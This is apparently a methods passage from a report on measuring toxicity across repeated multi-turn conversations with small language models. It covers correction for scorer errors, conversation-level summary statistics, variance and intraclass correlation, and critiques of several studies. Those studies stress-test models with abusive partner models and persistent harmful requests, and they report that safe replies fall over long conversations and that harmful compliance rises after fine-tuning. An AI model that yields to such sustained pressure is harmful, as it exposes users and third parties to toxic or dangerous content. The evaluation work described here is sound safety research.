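An evaluator who scored half of fifty runs before an update to the scoring tool and half after it could mistake the effect of the update for a difference between runs. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend scoring all texts with the same version and publishing the date. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest scoring a fixed set of texts every time. If those scores change, the old results need rescoring.

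Perspective will soon be unavailable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and February 2026 as the deadline for new access requests, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 29 in which researchers used it to filter toxic text out of training data. When Perspective also scores the output of a model trained on that data, it is likely to miss the same kinds of toxic text that it missed while filtering.

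After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat an old experiment and score the new replies in the original way. If the first researchers published their transcripts, others can score the old and new replies with a different classifier and see whether the pattern holds, but the new rates won't be comparable with the published ones. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can test how closely another classifier matches Perspective. Evaluators who already have access to Perspective can still score saved transcripts before the end of December.

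For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible and open classifiers with clearly identified versions. OpenAI's moderation tool could have the same problem as Perspective, because users request the "latest" version and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. A downloaded copy of Detoxify stays the same, so it is the better choice for repeated runs, despite its trouble with quotations.

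### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

A single false alarm is enough to flag a conversation, so small error rates add up over its replies. The scorer's sensitivity is the share of toxic replies it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it leaves unflagged. If the specificity is 99 per cent and each mistake is independent of the others, a twelve-round conversation with no toxic replies stays unflagged with a probability of 0.99¹² = 0.886. The scorer therefore wrongly flags about 11 per cent of such conversations, or five or six in fifty.

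Conversations in Takács's experiment had about ten replies each, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one reply in a hundred would flag roughly 10 per cent of wholly clean conversations. Detoxify flagged only 7.75 per cent of all conversations, so its false alarms must have been either rarer than one in a hundred or concentrated in a few conversations.

False positives that cluster in one conversation are a bigger problem for studying extreme conversations than scattered ones. If false positives were independent, the chance of seven or more in twelve harmless replies would be less than one in a hundred billion. But if the partner keeps asking about a "stupid essay" and the model keeps repeating the phrase, Detoxify could flag all twelve replies and make a conversation with no hostility look extreme.

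For the overall rate of toxic replies, a standard formula corrects the errors on average. Let p be the observed rate, θ the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The observed rate combines the toxic replies that the scorer catches with the harmless ones that it flags:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

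θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With Takács's observed rate of 1.7 per cent, and assuming a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, the true rate is

(0.017 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.007 / 0.79 = 0.0089,

or about 0.9 per cent. Of the 4,050 replies, about 36 would then be toxic. Detoxify would have caught 29 of them and wrongly flagged 40 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes.

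When toxic replies are this rare, the answer depends mostly on the specificity. The table below keeps the observed rate at 1.7 per cent and the sensitivity at 80 per cent.

| Specificity | Clean 12-round conversations wrongly flagged | Corrected rate of toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 99.5% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 11.4% | 0.9% |
| 98.5% | 16.6% | 0.3% |
| 98% | 21.5% | Below zero |

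Measured error rates for Detoxify fall within this range. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared it with human labels on 1.25 million news comments at a threshold of 0.6. The original model had a sensitivity of 35 per cent and a specificity of 98.8 per cent, and the unbiased model had 70 and 98.2 per cent. Correcting an observed rate of 1.7 per cent for these errors gives 1.5 per cent for the original model and slightly less than zero for the unbiased one. News comments differ from chatbot replies, so neither figure is a reliable correction of Takács's result, but they show that the same observed rate can imply quite different true rates depending on which Detoxify model produced it.

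A rate can't be negative, so *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to a different task, sets negative results to zero. A zero set this way means that the scorer's expected mistakes could account for all the flags, but there may still have been toxic replies. The formula is just as unhelpful when the scorer flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge reported no defects in a batch of customer conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

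The error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the observed rate. A sensitivity measured on single replies can correct the rate of toxic replies, but not the rate of flagged conversations. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the scorer is weak, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Reusing error rates from one tested model on another is valid only if the scorer makes the same mistakes on both. Larsen's judge scored identical replies differently in 3.6 per cent of Qwen pairs and 0.4 per cent of Llama pairs, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

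### Checking replies by hand

The best estimates of an LLM judge's error rates come from the evaluator's own transcripts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using human-labelled examples to estimate these rates. For a single scenario with fifty runs, people can label every reply. At 150 words each, 600 replies come to 90,000 words, which takes about six hours to read.

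In a larger test, the readers can check all the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest. Suppose two readers check all 68 flagged replies in an experiment the size of Takács's, plus 1,000 of the 3,982 unflagged ones. In this invented example, 28 of the flagged replies and 2 of the sampled unflagged ones are toxic. At that rate, about 8 of all 3,982 unflagged replies would be toxic, making about 36 toxic replies in total. The true rate is therefore about 0.9 per cent, the sensitivity is 28/36, or 78 per cent, and the specificity is 99 per cent.

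The estimate of missed replies is uncertain because it rests on only two toxic replies found in the sample. If the readers had found four, the estimated number missed would double to 16 and the sensitivity would fall to 64 per cent. The evaluator can make the estimate steadier by checking more replies that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, as long as the calculation allows for the uneven sampling.

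The people labelling the replies need a written definition of toxicity and the messages leading up to each reply, but they shouldn't know its score or which model wrote it. Useful labels are "harmless", "quotes toxic words", "toxic in its own words" and "unsure". Two people should label the same replies separately and calculate their kappa before discussing disagreements. If they often disagree about quotations, the definition should be revised, along with any judge prompt based on it.

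Shuffling the replies keeps one unpleasant conversation from affecting how the readers judge the next reply. Afterwards, someone should read each extreme conversation in full, because the correction formula adjusts only the overall rate and doesn't show whether a particular conversation was hostile or merely full of quotations.

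## Summarising a conversation and measuring the spread

An evaluator who runs 50 conversations of 12 replies each gets 600 labels. The same labels can make a model look steady or erratic, depending on how the evaluator summarises them. For example, two invented models each gave 12 toxic replies in 50 conversations. The scattered model gave one in each of 12 conversations, while the concentrated model gave all 12 in a single conversation.

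### Counting replies and conversations

In the formulas below, n is the number of conversations, m is the number of replies in each, and x is the number of toxic replies in one conversation. Σx is the total number of toxic replies.

share of toxic replies = Σx / (n × m)

This is 12/600, or 2 per cent, for both models. It estimates how often a random reply will be toxic, but does not account for which conversation the reply came from. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, report this kind of rate for GPT-2, an early small model, with 4.2 per cent of its continuations of non-toxic prompts scoring 0.5 or more. They generated only one continuation per prompt, so they could not measure how much the continuations of one prompt differ.

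If conversations vary in length, dividing the total number of toxic replies by the total number of replies gives longer conversations more weight. Averaging each conversation's share of toxic replies weights them equally, but a conversation that crashed after one toxic reply counts as 100 per cent toxic.

share of flagged conversations = (conversations with x of at least 1) / n

The models differ on this measure, with 24 per cent for the scattered model and 2 per cent for the concentrated one. The figure shows how likely a conversation is to contain any toxic text, but it does not distinguish a conversation with one toxic reply from one with twelve.

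toxic replies per flagged conversation = Σx / (conversations with x of at least 1)

The scattered model scores 1 and the concentrated model 12. Multiplying each score by the model's share of flagged conversations gives the average number of toxic replies per conversation, which is 0.24 for both models. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly splits the scores of AI agents into whether a run succeeded and, if it did, how well. Statisticians call this kind of split a hurdle model.

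The average number of toxic replies per flagged conversation can mislead without the number of flagged conversations. In Takács's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average, but it had only one flagged conversation, which contained seven toxic replies. Llama3.2-3B averaged 1.33 across nine flagged conversations, so it gave more toxic replies in total, 12 against 7.

share of extreme conversations = (conversations with x greater than m/2) / n

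One of the concentrated model's 50 conversations is extreme, so its share is 2 per cent, while the scattered model's is zero. The cutoff is arbitrary, since a conversation with seven toxic replies out of twelve counts as extreme and one with six doesn't. An evaluator can avoid depending on it by also publishing how many conversations had each number of toxic replies. For the concentrated model, the list would show 49 conversations with none and one with twelve. Readers can calculate all the measures above from such a list.

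The remaining summary uses raw scores instead of labels. It takes the highest score in each conversation and averages these over all conversations:

average highest score = Σ(highest score in the conversation) / n

Suppose every toxic reply scores 0.9 and every other reply 0.05. The highest score in a conversation then averages 0.25 for the scattered model and 0.07 for the concentrated one. This measure doesn't require a threshold, but it uses only one reply per conversation, so it is sensitive to a single scoring mistake and doesn't reflect how long the toxicity lasted.

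| Summary | Scattered model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic replies | 2% | 2% |
| Share of flagged conversations | 24% | 2% |
| Toxic replies per flagged conversation | 1 | 12 |
| Share of extreme conversations | 0% | 2% |
| Average highest score | 0.25 | 0.07 |

If an evaluator published only the flagged share or the average highest score, the concentrated model would look much safer, even though it had by far the most toxic conversation.

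### Why maximum scores rise with more samples

Two of these summaries have well-known counterparts in tests of single prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) had each model continue every prompt 25 times and scored the results with Perspective. Its "expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Its "toxicity probability" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, the figures were 0.51 and 48 per cent. Researchers still use both measures. *UniDetox* (2025), for example, calculates them with Detoxify.

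The formulas are the same as for the average highest score and the share of flagged conversations, but they are applied to a prompt instead of a conversation. The 25 continuations are generated separately from the same prompt, whereas each of the twelve replies in a conversation becomes part of the context for the next.

Both measures increase with the number of samples, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out. Another sample can raise the highest score or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it. If each sample independently has probability p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic sample among k is

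1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is 1 per cent, the probability is 22 per cent for 25 samples and 63 per cent for 100. Gehman and colleagues showed the effect in text that models generated without a prompt. They generated 10,000 texts per model, repeatedly drew a smaller number at random, and averaged the highest score from each draw. For GPT-2, this average, called the expected maximum, was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100.

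The number of samples also explains most of the gap between GPT-2's two results on non-toxic prompts, which were 4.2 per cent with one continuation and 48 per cent with 25. If every prompt had a 4.2 per cent risk per continuation, 25 continuations should give 66 per cent. The 48 per cent result is probably lower because some prompts are much riskier than others, so many of the toxic continuations come from the same prompts. The comparison is rough because Jigsaw retrained Perspective between the two studies.

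The share of prompts that get at least one harmful answer can become very large with enough samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counted harmful answers to 313 harmful requests, which tests compliance rather than toxicity. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when asked once at temperature 0. When asked 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

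Multiplying k by p gives nearly the same answer as the formula above only when the product is small. Angell and colleagues apply this shortcut to a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and get 1, which is the expected number of harmful answers. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

Taking more samples per prompt can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model has a 1 per cent risk of a flagged response on every prompt, and another has a 50 per cent risk on one prompt in ten and none on the rest. The expected share of prompts with at least one flagged response is 1 per cent for the first model and 5 per cent for the second with one sample per prompt, but 22 and 10 per cent with 25 samples. Angell and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind between a Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 samples. Adding rounds to a conversation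 can cause the same problem, so evaluators should compare flagged shares and highest scores only between conversations of equal length.

They should also check definitions. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026), which tested seven models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, uses Gehman's names for different quantities. It describes toxicity probability as the average toxicity score, written as a percentage, and expected maximum toxicity as the highest score a model could reach on a type of prompt. With the scores assumed above, toxicity probability under this definition would be 6.7 per cent for both invented models, while under Gehman's it would be 24 per cent for one and 2 per cent for the other.

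The published numbers don't fit these definitions. On toxic prompts, Mistral 7B has a toxicity probability of 99.5 per cent and a maximum of 0.86, but an average can't be higher than the maximum. The other six models have the same problem. The numbers would be possible under Gehman's definitions, so Zhang and colleagues may have calculated the usual measures and described them wrongly.

### Percentile gaps and stability scores

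The summaries so far describe how much toxicity there was. Other researchers have measured directly how much repeated runs differ, though on other tasks. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated ten conversations for each instruction and scored how well the model completed the task, from 0 to 100. They define unreliability as

U = 90th percentile of the scores − 10th percentile of the scores.

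About 90% of runs score at or below the 90th percentile, so U is the gap between a very good run and a very bad one. It suits tasks where bad runs are common. Laban and Hayashi found an average gap of about 50 points in conversations that revealed the instruction bit by bit.

The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles works badly for rare toxicity. If each conversation is scored by its share of toxic replies, the scattered model has a 90th percentile of 8.3 per cent (one reply in twelve) and a 10th percentile of zero, so its gap is 8.3 points. The concentrated model's gap is zero because 49 of its 50 conversations have no toxic replies, so it counts as perfectly consistent by this measure. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles, an option Laban and Hayashi mention, would not help, because only one conversation in fifty has toxic replies. Ten runs would also have only an 18 per cent chance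 of including such a conversation.

Larsen's Safety Stability Index has the same blind spot. For each prompt, Larsen collected twenty replies, five at each of four temperatures. The index is the share of replies with the most common label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance):

SSI = (replies with the most common label) / (all replies to the prompt).

The index ranges from 1/3, when the three labels are equally common, to 1, when all the replies have the same label. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. An evaluator could apply the index to conversations by labelling each one as clean, flagged but not extreme, or extreme. The scattered model would then score 38/50, or 0.76, and count as unstable, while the concentrated model would score 0.98.

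The index also doesn't depend on which label is most common, so a model that always complies with a harmful request gets a perfect score. Two of Larsen's example prompts had similar indices, 0.55 and 0.50, but the model fully complied seven times out of twenty with the first and three times with the second.

Larsen also reports a flip rate, the share of prompts whose replies did not all get the same label. Like toxicity probability, it rises with the number of replies sampled per prompt. If each reply to a prompt has a 2 per cent chance of getting the less common label, the chance that the labels differ is about 10 per cent with five replies and 33 per cent with twenty.

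### Separating the sources of variation

When an evaluator runs several scenarios, replies can differ because the scenarios differ, because conversations within a scenario differ, or because replies within a conversation differ. The law of total variance makes it possible to measure these separately. It states that the variance of a set of values equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Applying it twice, first to scenarios and then to the conversations within them, gives

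total variance = variance between scenario averages
+ average variance between conversations in the same scenario
+ average variance between replies in the same conversation.

Each reply counts as 1 if it is toxic and 0 if not, so the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of toxic replies. Suppose each invented model's fifty conversations were with a hostile partner, and the evaluator adds fifty neutral conversations per model with no toxic replies. The overall share falls to 1 per cent, and the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for both models.

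| Source of variance | Scattered model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two scenarios | 0.0001 (1%) | 0.0001 (1%) |
| Between conversations in the same scenario | 0.0006 (6%) | 0.0098 (99%) |
| Between replies in the same conversation | 0.0092 (93%) | 0 (0%) |

The scenario accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance, even though every toxic reply came from the hostile scenario. The share is small because the two scenario averages, 0 and 2 per cent, are close together, while each reply is scored either 0 or 1. When toxic replies are rare, the scenario can therefore matter even if it accounts for little of the variance.

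Even if all conversations carry the same risk, a few will happen to contain a toxic reply. With twelve independent replies per conversation, chance alone puts about 8 per cent of the variance between conversations. The scattered model's 6 per cent therefore doesn't show that some of its conversations were riskier than others.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a two-level version for tests made up of questions. Wang calls the variance between questions "data noise" (V in Miller's formula) and the variance between a model's answers to the same question "prediction noise" (S). For whole conversations, the scenario takes the place of the question, so the spread between repeated runs is prediction noise. Wang and Miller both recommend averaging it away, but an evaluator looking for extreme conversations needs to keep the individual results, because averaging removes the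 variation under study.

The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a programming test, Wang found that data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Miller's true/false example predicts this pattern.

Wang also compares two ways of estimating prediction noise. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 scenarios five times each. The first method averages the results within each of the five rounds and takes the variance of those five averages. The second takes the variance of each scenario's five runs, averages these 100 variances and divides by 100. Both estimate the same quantity, but in Wang's simulation the first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second because it relied on only five numbers.

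### The dispersion ratio and the intraclass correlation

For a single scenario, the dispersion ratio compares the spread between conversations with the spread that chance would produce:

dispersion ratio = (variance of x) / (m × p × (1 − p)).

The denominator is the binomial variance, which x would have if every reply were independently toxic with the same probability p. For both invented models it is 12 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.235. The actual variance is 0.186 for the scattered model and 2.88 for the concentrated one, so the ratios are about 0.8 and 12. Independent replies give a ratio near 1, though chance can move it somewhat in either direction, and a higher ratio indicates overdispersion. The scattered model's ratio is slightly below 1 because none of its conversations has two toxic replies, while independent replies would produce about one such conversation in fifty.

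If conversations differ in length, the evaluator can calculate (x − mp)² / (mp(1 − p)) for each conversation, using its own m, then add up the results and divide by n − 1.

The intraclass correlation measures how alike replies from the same conversation are. Medical researchers use it in trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, since patients at one clinic tend to have similar outcomes. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives a common way to estimate it. For conversations of equal length, the evaluator first calculates B, which is m times the variance of the conversations' toxic shares, and W, the average variance of the labels within conversations. Both use the usual small-sample corrections. Then

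variance between conversations = (B − W) / m,

intraclass correlation = (variance between conversations) / (variance between conversations + W).

For the concentrated model, B is 0.24 and W is zero, so the correlation is 1. For the scattered model, B is 0.0155 and W is 0.0200, so the estimated correlation is −0.02, which is consistent with no correlation.

Subtracting W removes the variation between conversations that chance alone would cause. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula without this subtraction. Leaving it out makes little difference with the 64 runs per question that the paper used for most models, but with twelve replies per conversation the formula would give the scattered model 0.06 instead of −0.02.

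A correlation is easier to interpret as a probability. If one reply in a conversation is toxic, the chance that another reply picked at random from the same conversation is also toxic is

p + (intraclass correlation) × (1 − p).

If two outputs each have a 2 per cent chance of being toxic, learning that one is toxic raises the chance for the other to 31 per cent when their correlation is 0.3, and leaves it at 2 per cent when they are uncorrelated.

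The two measures are closely related:

dispersion ratio ≈ 1 + (m − 1) × (intraclass correlation).

The concentrated model's ratio is thus 1 + 11 × 1 = 12. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya (2017) derive such a link between correlation and dispersion ratio in *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios*, using a model in which each group has its own underlying rate. Here, each conversation would have a randomly drawn toxicity rate, and its replies would be independent given that rate. A correlation of 0.1 would give a dispersion ratio of 2.1 with twelve replies per conversation and 3.3 with twenty-four. The correlation is therefore the better measure for comparing conversations of different lengths.

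A high intraclass correlation can be good or bad, depending on what the groups are. Mustahsan and colleagues group repeated runs by question, so a high value means that a model does equally well each time it tries the same question. In their example, two agents are both right 73 per cent of the time, but one has a correlation of 0.66 and the other, which is much less predictable, has 0.30. When replies are grouped by conversation, a high value means that some conversations are far more toxic than others.

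The first kind of correlation also determines how many runs an evaluator needs to tell scenarios apart. According to *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the reliability of an average over k runs is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

where ICC is the intraclass correlation for single runs. To reach a reliability of 0.8, an evaluator would need three runs per scenario at a correlation of 0.66 and ten at 0.30.

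Evaluators should calculate the correlation between replies separately for each scenario. Suppose replies are independent in both of two scenarios, with a toxicity rate of 20 per cent in one and zero in the other. Pooling equal numbers of conversations from each gives a correlation of 0.11, although neither scenario has any clustering. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* gives another reason, which is that the correlation for a yes/no outcome depends on how common the outcome is. Some software also reports a version based on log-odds, which replaces W with π²/3 (about 3.29) and isn't interchangeable with the version that uses W.

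When toxic replies are rare, both measures can depend on a single conversation. In the earlier example, where all eight toxic replies came from one of fifty conversations, the dispersion ratio is 8.1 and the intraclass correlation is 0.64. Without that conversation there would be no toxic replies, and the evaluator could not calculate either measure.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the replies. Six clean replies followed by six toxic ones give the same result as twelve replies that alternate between clean and toxic, although only the first pattern suggests that something changed halfway through.

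## What repeated runs of small models have found

Takács's experiment appears to be the only one that repeats whole conversations with several small models and counts the toxic replies in each. Salmani and Lewis (2026) also repeated whole conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, but they counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, and only one of their three models is small. Fraser and colleagues repeated single prompts, as did Larsen.

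| Study | Small models | What the researchers repeated | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takács | Five, with 3 to 12 billion parameters | Conversations of up to 12 rounds | Toxic replies |
| Salmani and Lewis | Llama-3.2-3B | Conversations of up to 51 replies | Unsafe replies |
| Fraser and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, before and after fine-tuning | A benchmark of 440 single prompts | Fulfilled requests, and toxicity scores for some replies |
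| Larsen | Four, with 7 to 12 billion parameters | 876 single prompts | Refusal, partial compliance and full compliance |

### Fifty conversations with each model

In Takács's experiment, six models played a helpful assistant while Mistral-7B, instructed to be abusive, played the conversation partner. The paper is undated, but its newest references are from 2025. Detoxify scored 68 of the 4,050 replies (1.7 per cent) above 0.5, and all 68 came from 31 conversations.

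| Tested model | Parameters (billions) | Flagged conversations | Toxic replies per flagged conversation | Toxic replies in total | Average round of first toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 3.2 | 9 (18%) | 1.33 | 12 | 3.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.3 | 4 (8%) | 1.50 | 6 | 4.25 |
| Zephyr-7B | 7.2 | 3 (6%) | 1.67 | 5 | 6.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 1 (2%) | 7.00 | 7 | 6.00 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.2 | 9 (18%) | 3.00 | 27 | 5.89 |
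| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7 | 5 (10%) | 2.20 | 11 | 5.80 |

Each total is the number of flagged conversations multiplied by the number of toxic replies per flagged conversation. Mixtral is far too large to be a small model, and Mistral-Nemo is at the upper limit. The percentages imply fifty conversations per model, so 26 of the five small models' 250 conversations were flagged. Two of the 26 were extreme, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-Nemo-12B.

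Llama3.2-3B and Mistral-Nemo-12B had the same number of flagged conversations, but Mistral-Nemo gave more than twice as many toxic replies. With only fifty runs per model, many of the differences between models could be due to chance. For example, Llama3.2-3B had nine flagged conversations and Mistral-7B had four, which is weak evidence that Llama3.2-3B is easier to prompt into toxic replies.

In one set of conversations, Mistral-7B played both the assistant and the abusive partner. As the assistant, it gave six toxic replies out of at most 600, or about 1 per cent. Across the whole experiment, 98.1 per cent of its messages as the abusive partner were toxic. Because the same trained model played both roles, the instructions in the system prompt made a much larger difference than the choice among the six models.

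*Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025) simulated online discussions with models that included LLaMa-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, and told some participants to act as trolls. The other participants rarely turned toxic when their prompts only told them to behave like people. When their prompts also told them to respond to toxic content, they became more toxic as the number of trolls grew. A low rate of toxic replies from a model playing a helpful assistant is therefore poor evidence of how toxic the same model will be when playing a game character or forum user.

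Takács also ran 450 neutral conversations but reports no toxicity rate for them. The rate is probably close to zero, since few people discussing their morning routine use insults that the model could repeat. But without it, the experiment can't show how much of the toxicity the hostile partner caused.

### Frequent failures and severe failures

Takács divides the models into two groups. Most showed what the paper calls frequency-based vulnerability, meaning that they gave a few toxic replies in several conversations, but toxic replies never made up more than half of any conversation. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B showed severity-based vulnerability, because each had one conversation in which most replies were toxic.

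The distinction is useful for describing conversations and matches the difference between the scattered and concentrated models described earlier, but it is a weak way to classify these six models. Qwen2.5-7B is in the severe group because of seven toxic replies in a single conversation. If that conversation ran the full twelve rounds, it would not have counted as extreme with one fewer toxic reply.

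Mistral-Nemo had one extreme conversation and also tied for the most flagged conversations. If the extreme conversation ran to the end, it contained between seven and twelve toxic replies, which leaves 15 to 20 for the other eight flagged conversations, or about two each.

The paper suggests that Qwen's rare but severe failure may be a sign that its safety training stops working entirely once something gets past it. A single conversation can't establish this, and the replies Takács quotes from the experiment are helpful ones that repeat the partner's insults. According to the abstract, some models, like Qwen2.5, give up to seven times as many toxic replies per conversation as others, but the table supports a ratio of only about five (7.00 against 1.33).

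Takács also concludes from the timing of the first toxic reply that larger models fail later but more severely. However, the two models whose first toxic reply came latest on average, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, are about the same size as Mistral-7B. Mixtral, by far the largest model, failed less severely than either of the models that had an extreme conversation.

Llama3.2-3B's toxic replies tended to come early, which doesn't suggest that long exposure to abuse gradually weakened its safety training. The model rarely gave more than one or two toxic replies in a twelve-round conversation, and its first came in round 3.22 on average. If the risk were the same in every round, a conversation's only toxic reply would come at round 6.5 on average.

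### Counts that do not add up

The paper contains some errors that affect how reliable its figures are. One that is easy to correct is the statement that models averaged 2.2 toxic messages in "the 68 dialogues where any toxicity occurred". There were actually 68 toxic messages in 31 dialogues, which gives the average of 2.2.

The total number of conversations is harder to work out. Nine flagged conversations are 18 per cent of fifty, and fifty conversations for each of six models would make 300, but the text gives the total as 400. Neither total fits the 4,050 replies well. With at most twelve rounds each, 300 conversations could contain no more than 3,600 replies, while 400 full conversations would contain 4,800. There must have been at least 338 conversations, and if there were 400, many stopped early.

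The share of flagged conversations is therefore either 7.75 per cent (31 of 400) or 10.3 per cent (31 of 300). The flagged conversations in the table add up to 31, so any conversations missing from the table had no toxic replies. If the missing hundred were extra runs of the same six models, some percentages in the table are too high. For instance, Qwen might have had one flagged conversation out of a hundred or more, rather than one out of fifty.

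The paper also doesn't specify whether all fifty conversations with a model began with the same opening message. If the openings varied, part of the spread between conversations came from differences between scenarios rather than from repeating the same one. The number of toxic replies per flagged conversation doesn't depend on any of these uncertainties, so it is the most reliable part of the table.

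### Persistent requests and longer conversations

Salmani and Lewis tested a different kind of pressure, in which a second copy of the same model played a user who kept repeating a harmful request. Each model faced two such requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, scored every reply.

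For short conversations, the researchers built trees in which each side wrote two alternative messages at every step, so one opening request branched into 2,048 conversations after eleven messages. They built ten trees for each model and request. For long conversations, they ran 2,500 conversations without branching for each model and request, with 51 replies in each.

All of Llama-3.2-3B's first replies were safe. By the sixth reply, the share of safe replies had fallen to 43 per cent for the medical request and 61 per cent for the weapons request. By the last reply of the long conversations, it was 22 and 44 per cent, respectively. The share fell in a similar way for the two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-26B.

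The trees contain fewer independent observations than their size suggests. Ten trees have only 20 first replies between them, and all 20,480 sixth replies descend from those 20. If a first reply happens to concede something, that concession is part of every later conversation in half of its tree.

The published figures are also averages over all conversations. A safe share of 22 per cent could mean that about a fifth of the conversations stayed safe while the rest became permanently unsafe, or that nearly every conversation switched between safe and unsafe. The researchers have the labels to tell which happened, but they released only aggregate results and withheld the full logs to limit misuse.

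The rates of unsafe replies can't be used to estimate rates of toxic ones. Unsafe replies became the majority in most of these tests, while toxic replies were rare in Takács's, and an answer about medication can be unsafe without being toxic. The warning about conversation length still applies to toxicity, since a test of only Llama-3.2-3B's first reply would have found no problem.

*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), ran each scenario twice and found that overall failure rates were stable, but the two conversations rarely matched. In 35 per cent of the sycophancy pairs, the conversations took different paths but the assistant behaved the same way on the point being tested. In another 38 per cent, the assistant's behaviour also differed, though often not enough to turn a pass into a fail.

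*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum thirty times. In every run, agents with a "moderately toxic" personality wrote more toxic posts than agents with milder personalities. Comments were more toxic than opening posts, but the study found no further rise as threads went on. A forum's totals combine the behaviour of many agents, so a few bad exchanges hardly affect them.

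A hostile partner may also make conversations less predictable in other ways. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) simulated debates and counted the rounds needed to reach agreement. With a very toxic participant, debates between copies of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model took more than twice as long on average, and their length had a standard deviation of about 16 rounds. The LLaMA model also took longer but remained consistent. The study differs from a toxicity test of small models in both model size and measure, and longer debates can vary more in length.

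A change in behaviour does not always last. Of the four conversations in which Guey and colleagues saw a large model announce in round four that it was leaving, only one contained such an announcement in round five. Clean replies might likewise follow an early toxic one, as must have happened in most of Takács's flagged conversations with Llama3.2-3B.

### Repeating a benchmark on fine-tuned models

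Fraser and colleagues tested whether a safety benchmark gives the same result when repeated. They used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and measured the share of requests that a judge model marked as fulfilled. They tested Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, both in their original form and after fine-tuning on either Dolly or Alpaca, two collections of harmless instructions and answers.

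In the first experiment, the researchers ran the whole benchmark five times on each model at a temperature of 0.7. The five scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The researchers concluded that a lucky or unlucky run could change how someone interprets the result.

Each model was then fine-tuned five times on the same data, with only the random seed for training changed. The share of fulfilled requests varied most for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through the Dolly dataset, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about forty requests.

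The gap reflects both training and the sampling of replies. With sampling alone, the highest and lowest of five scores on 440 requests would differ by less than five percentage points on average, so the training seed probably mattered too. But this gap was the widest of many, and some would be unusually wide by chance.

Fifty repeated conversations with a fine-tuned small model measure how much that one model varies. Given the training result, the findings may not hold for a second copy trained in the same way.

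The researchers measured toxicity only for hate-speech requests, and only in replies that weren't refusals. They fine-tuned each model on Dolly and scored five sets of replies with Perspective after each pass through the data. Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's average score, its highest score and the spread between them. The average stayed fairly low, at around 0.3, but some replies were highly toxic. Llama-3.2-1B's average changed less, even though it fulfilled more requests.

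The Mistral result is evidence that a small model's average toxicity score can hide extreme replies. Every reply came from a fresh context, so the result doesn't show whether whole conversations can be extreme. The average of 0.3 covers only the hate-speech requests that the model didn't refuse.

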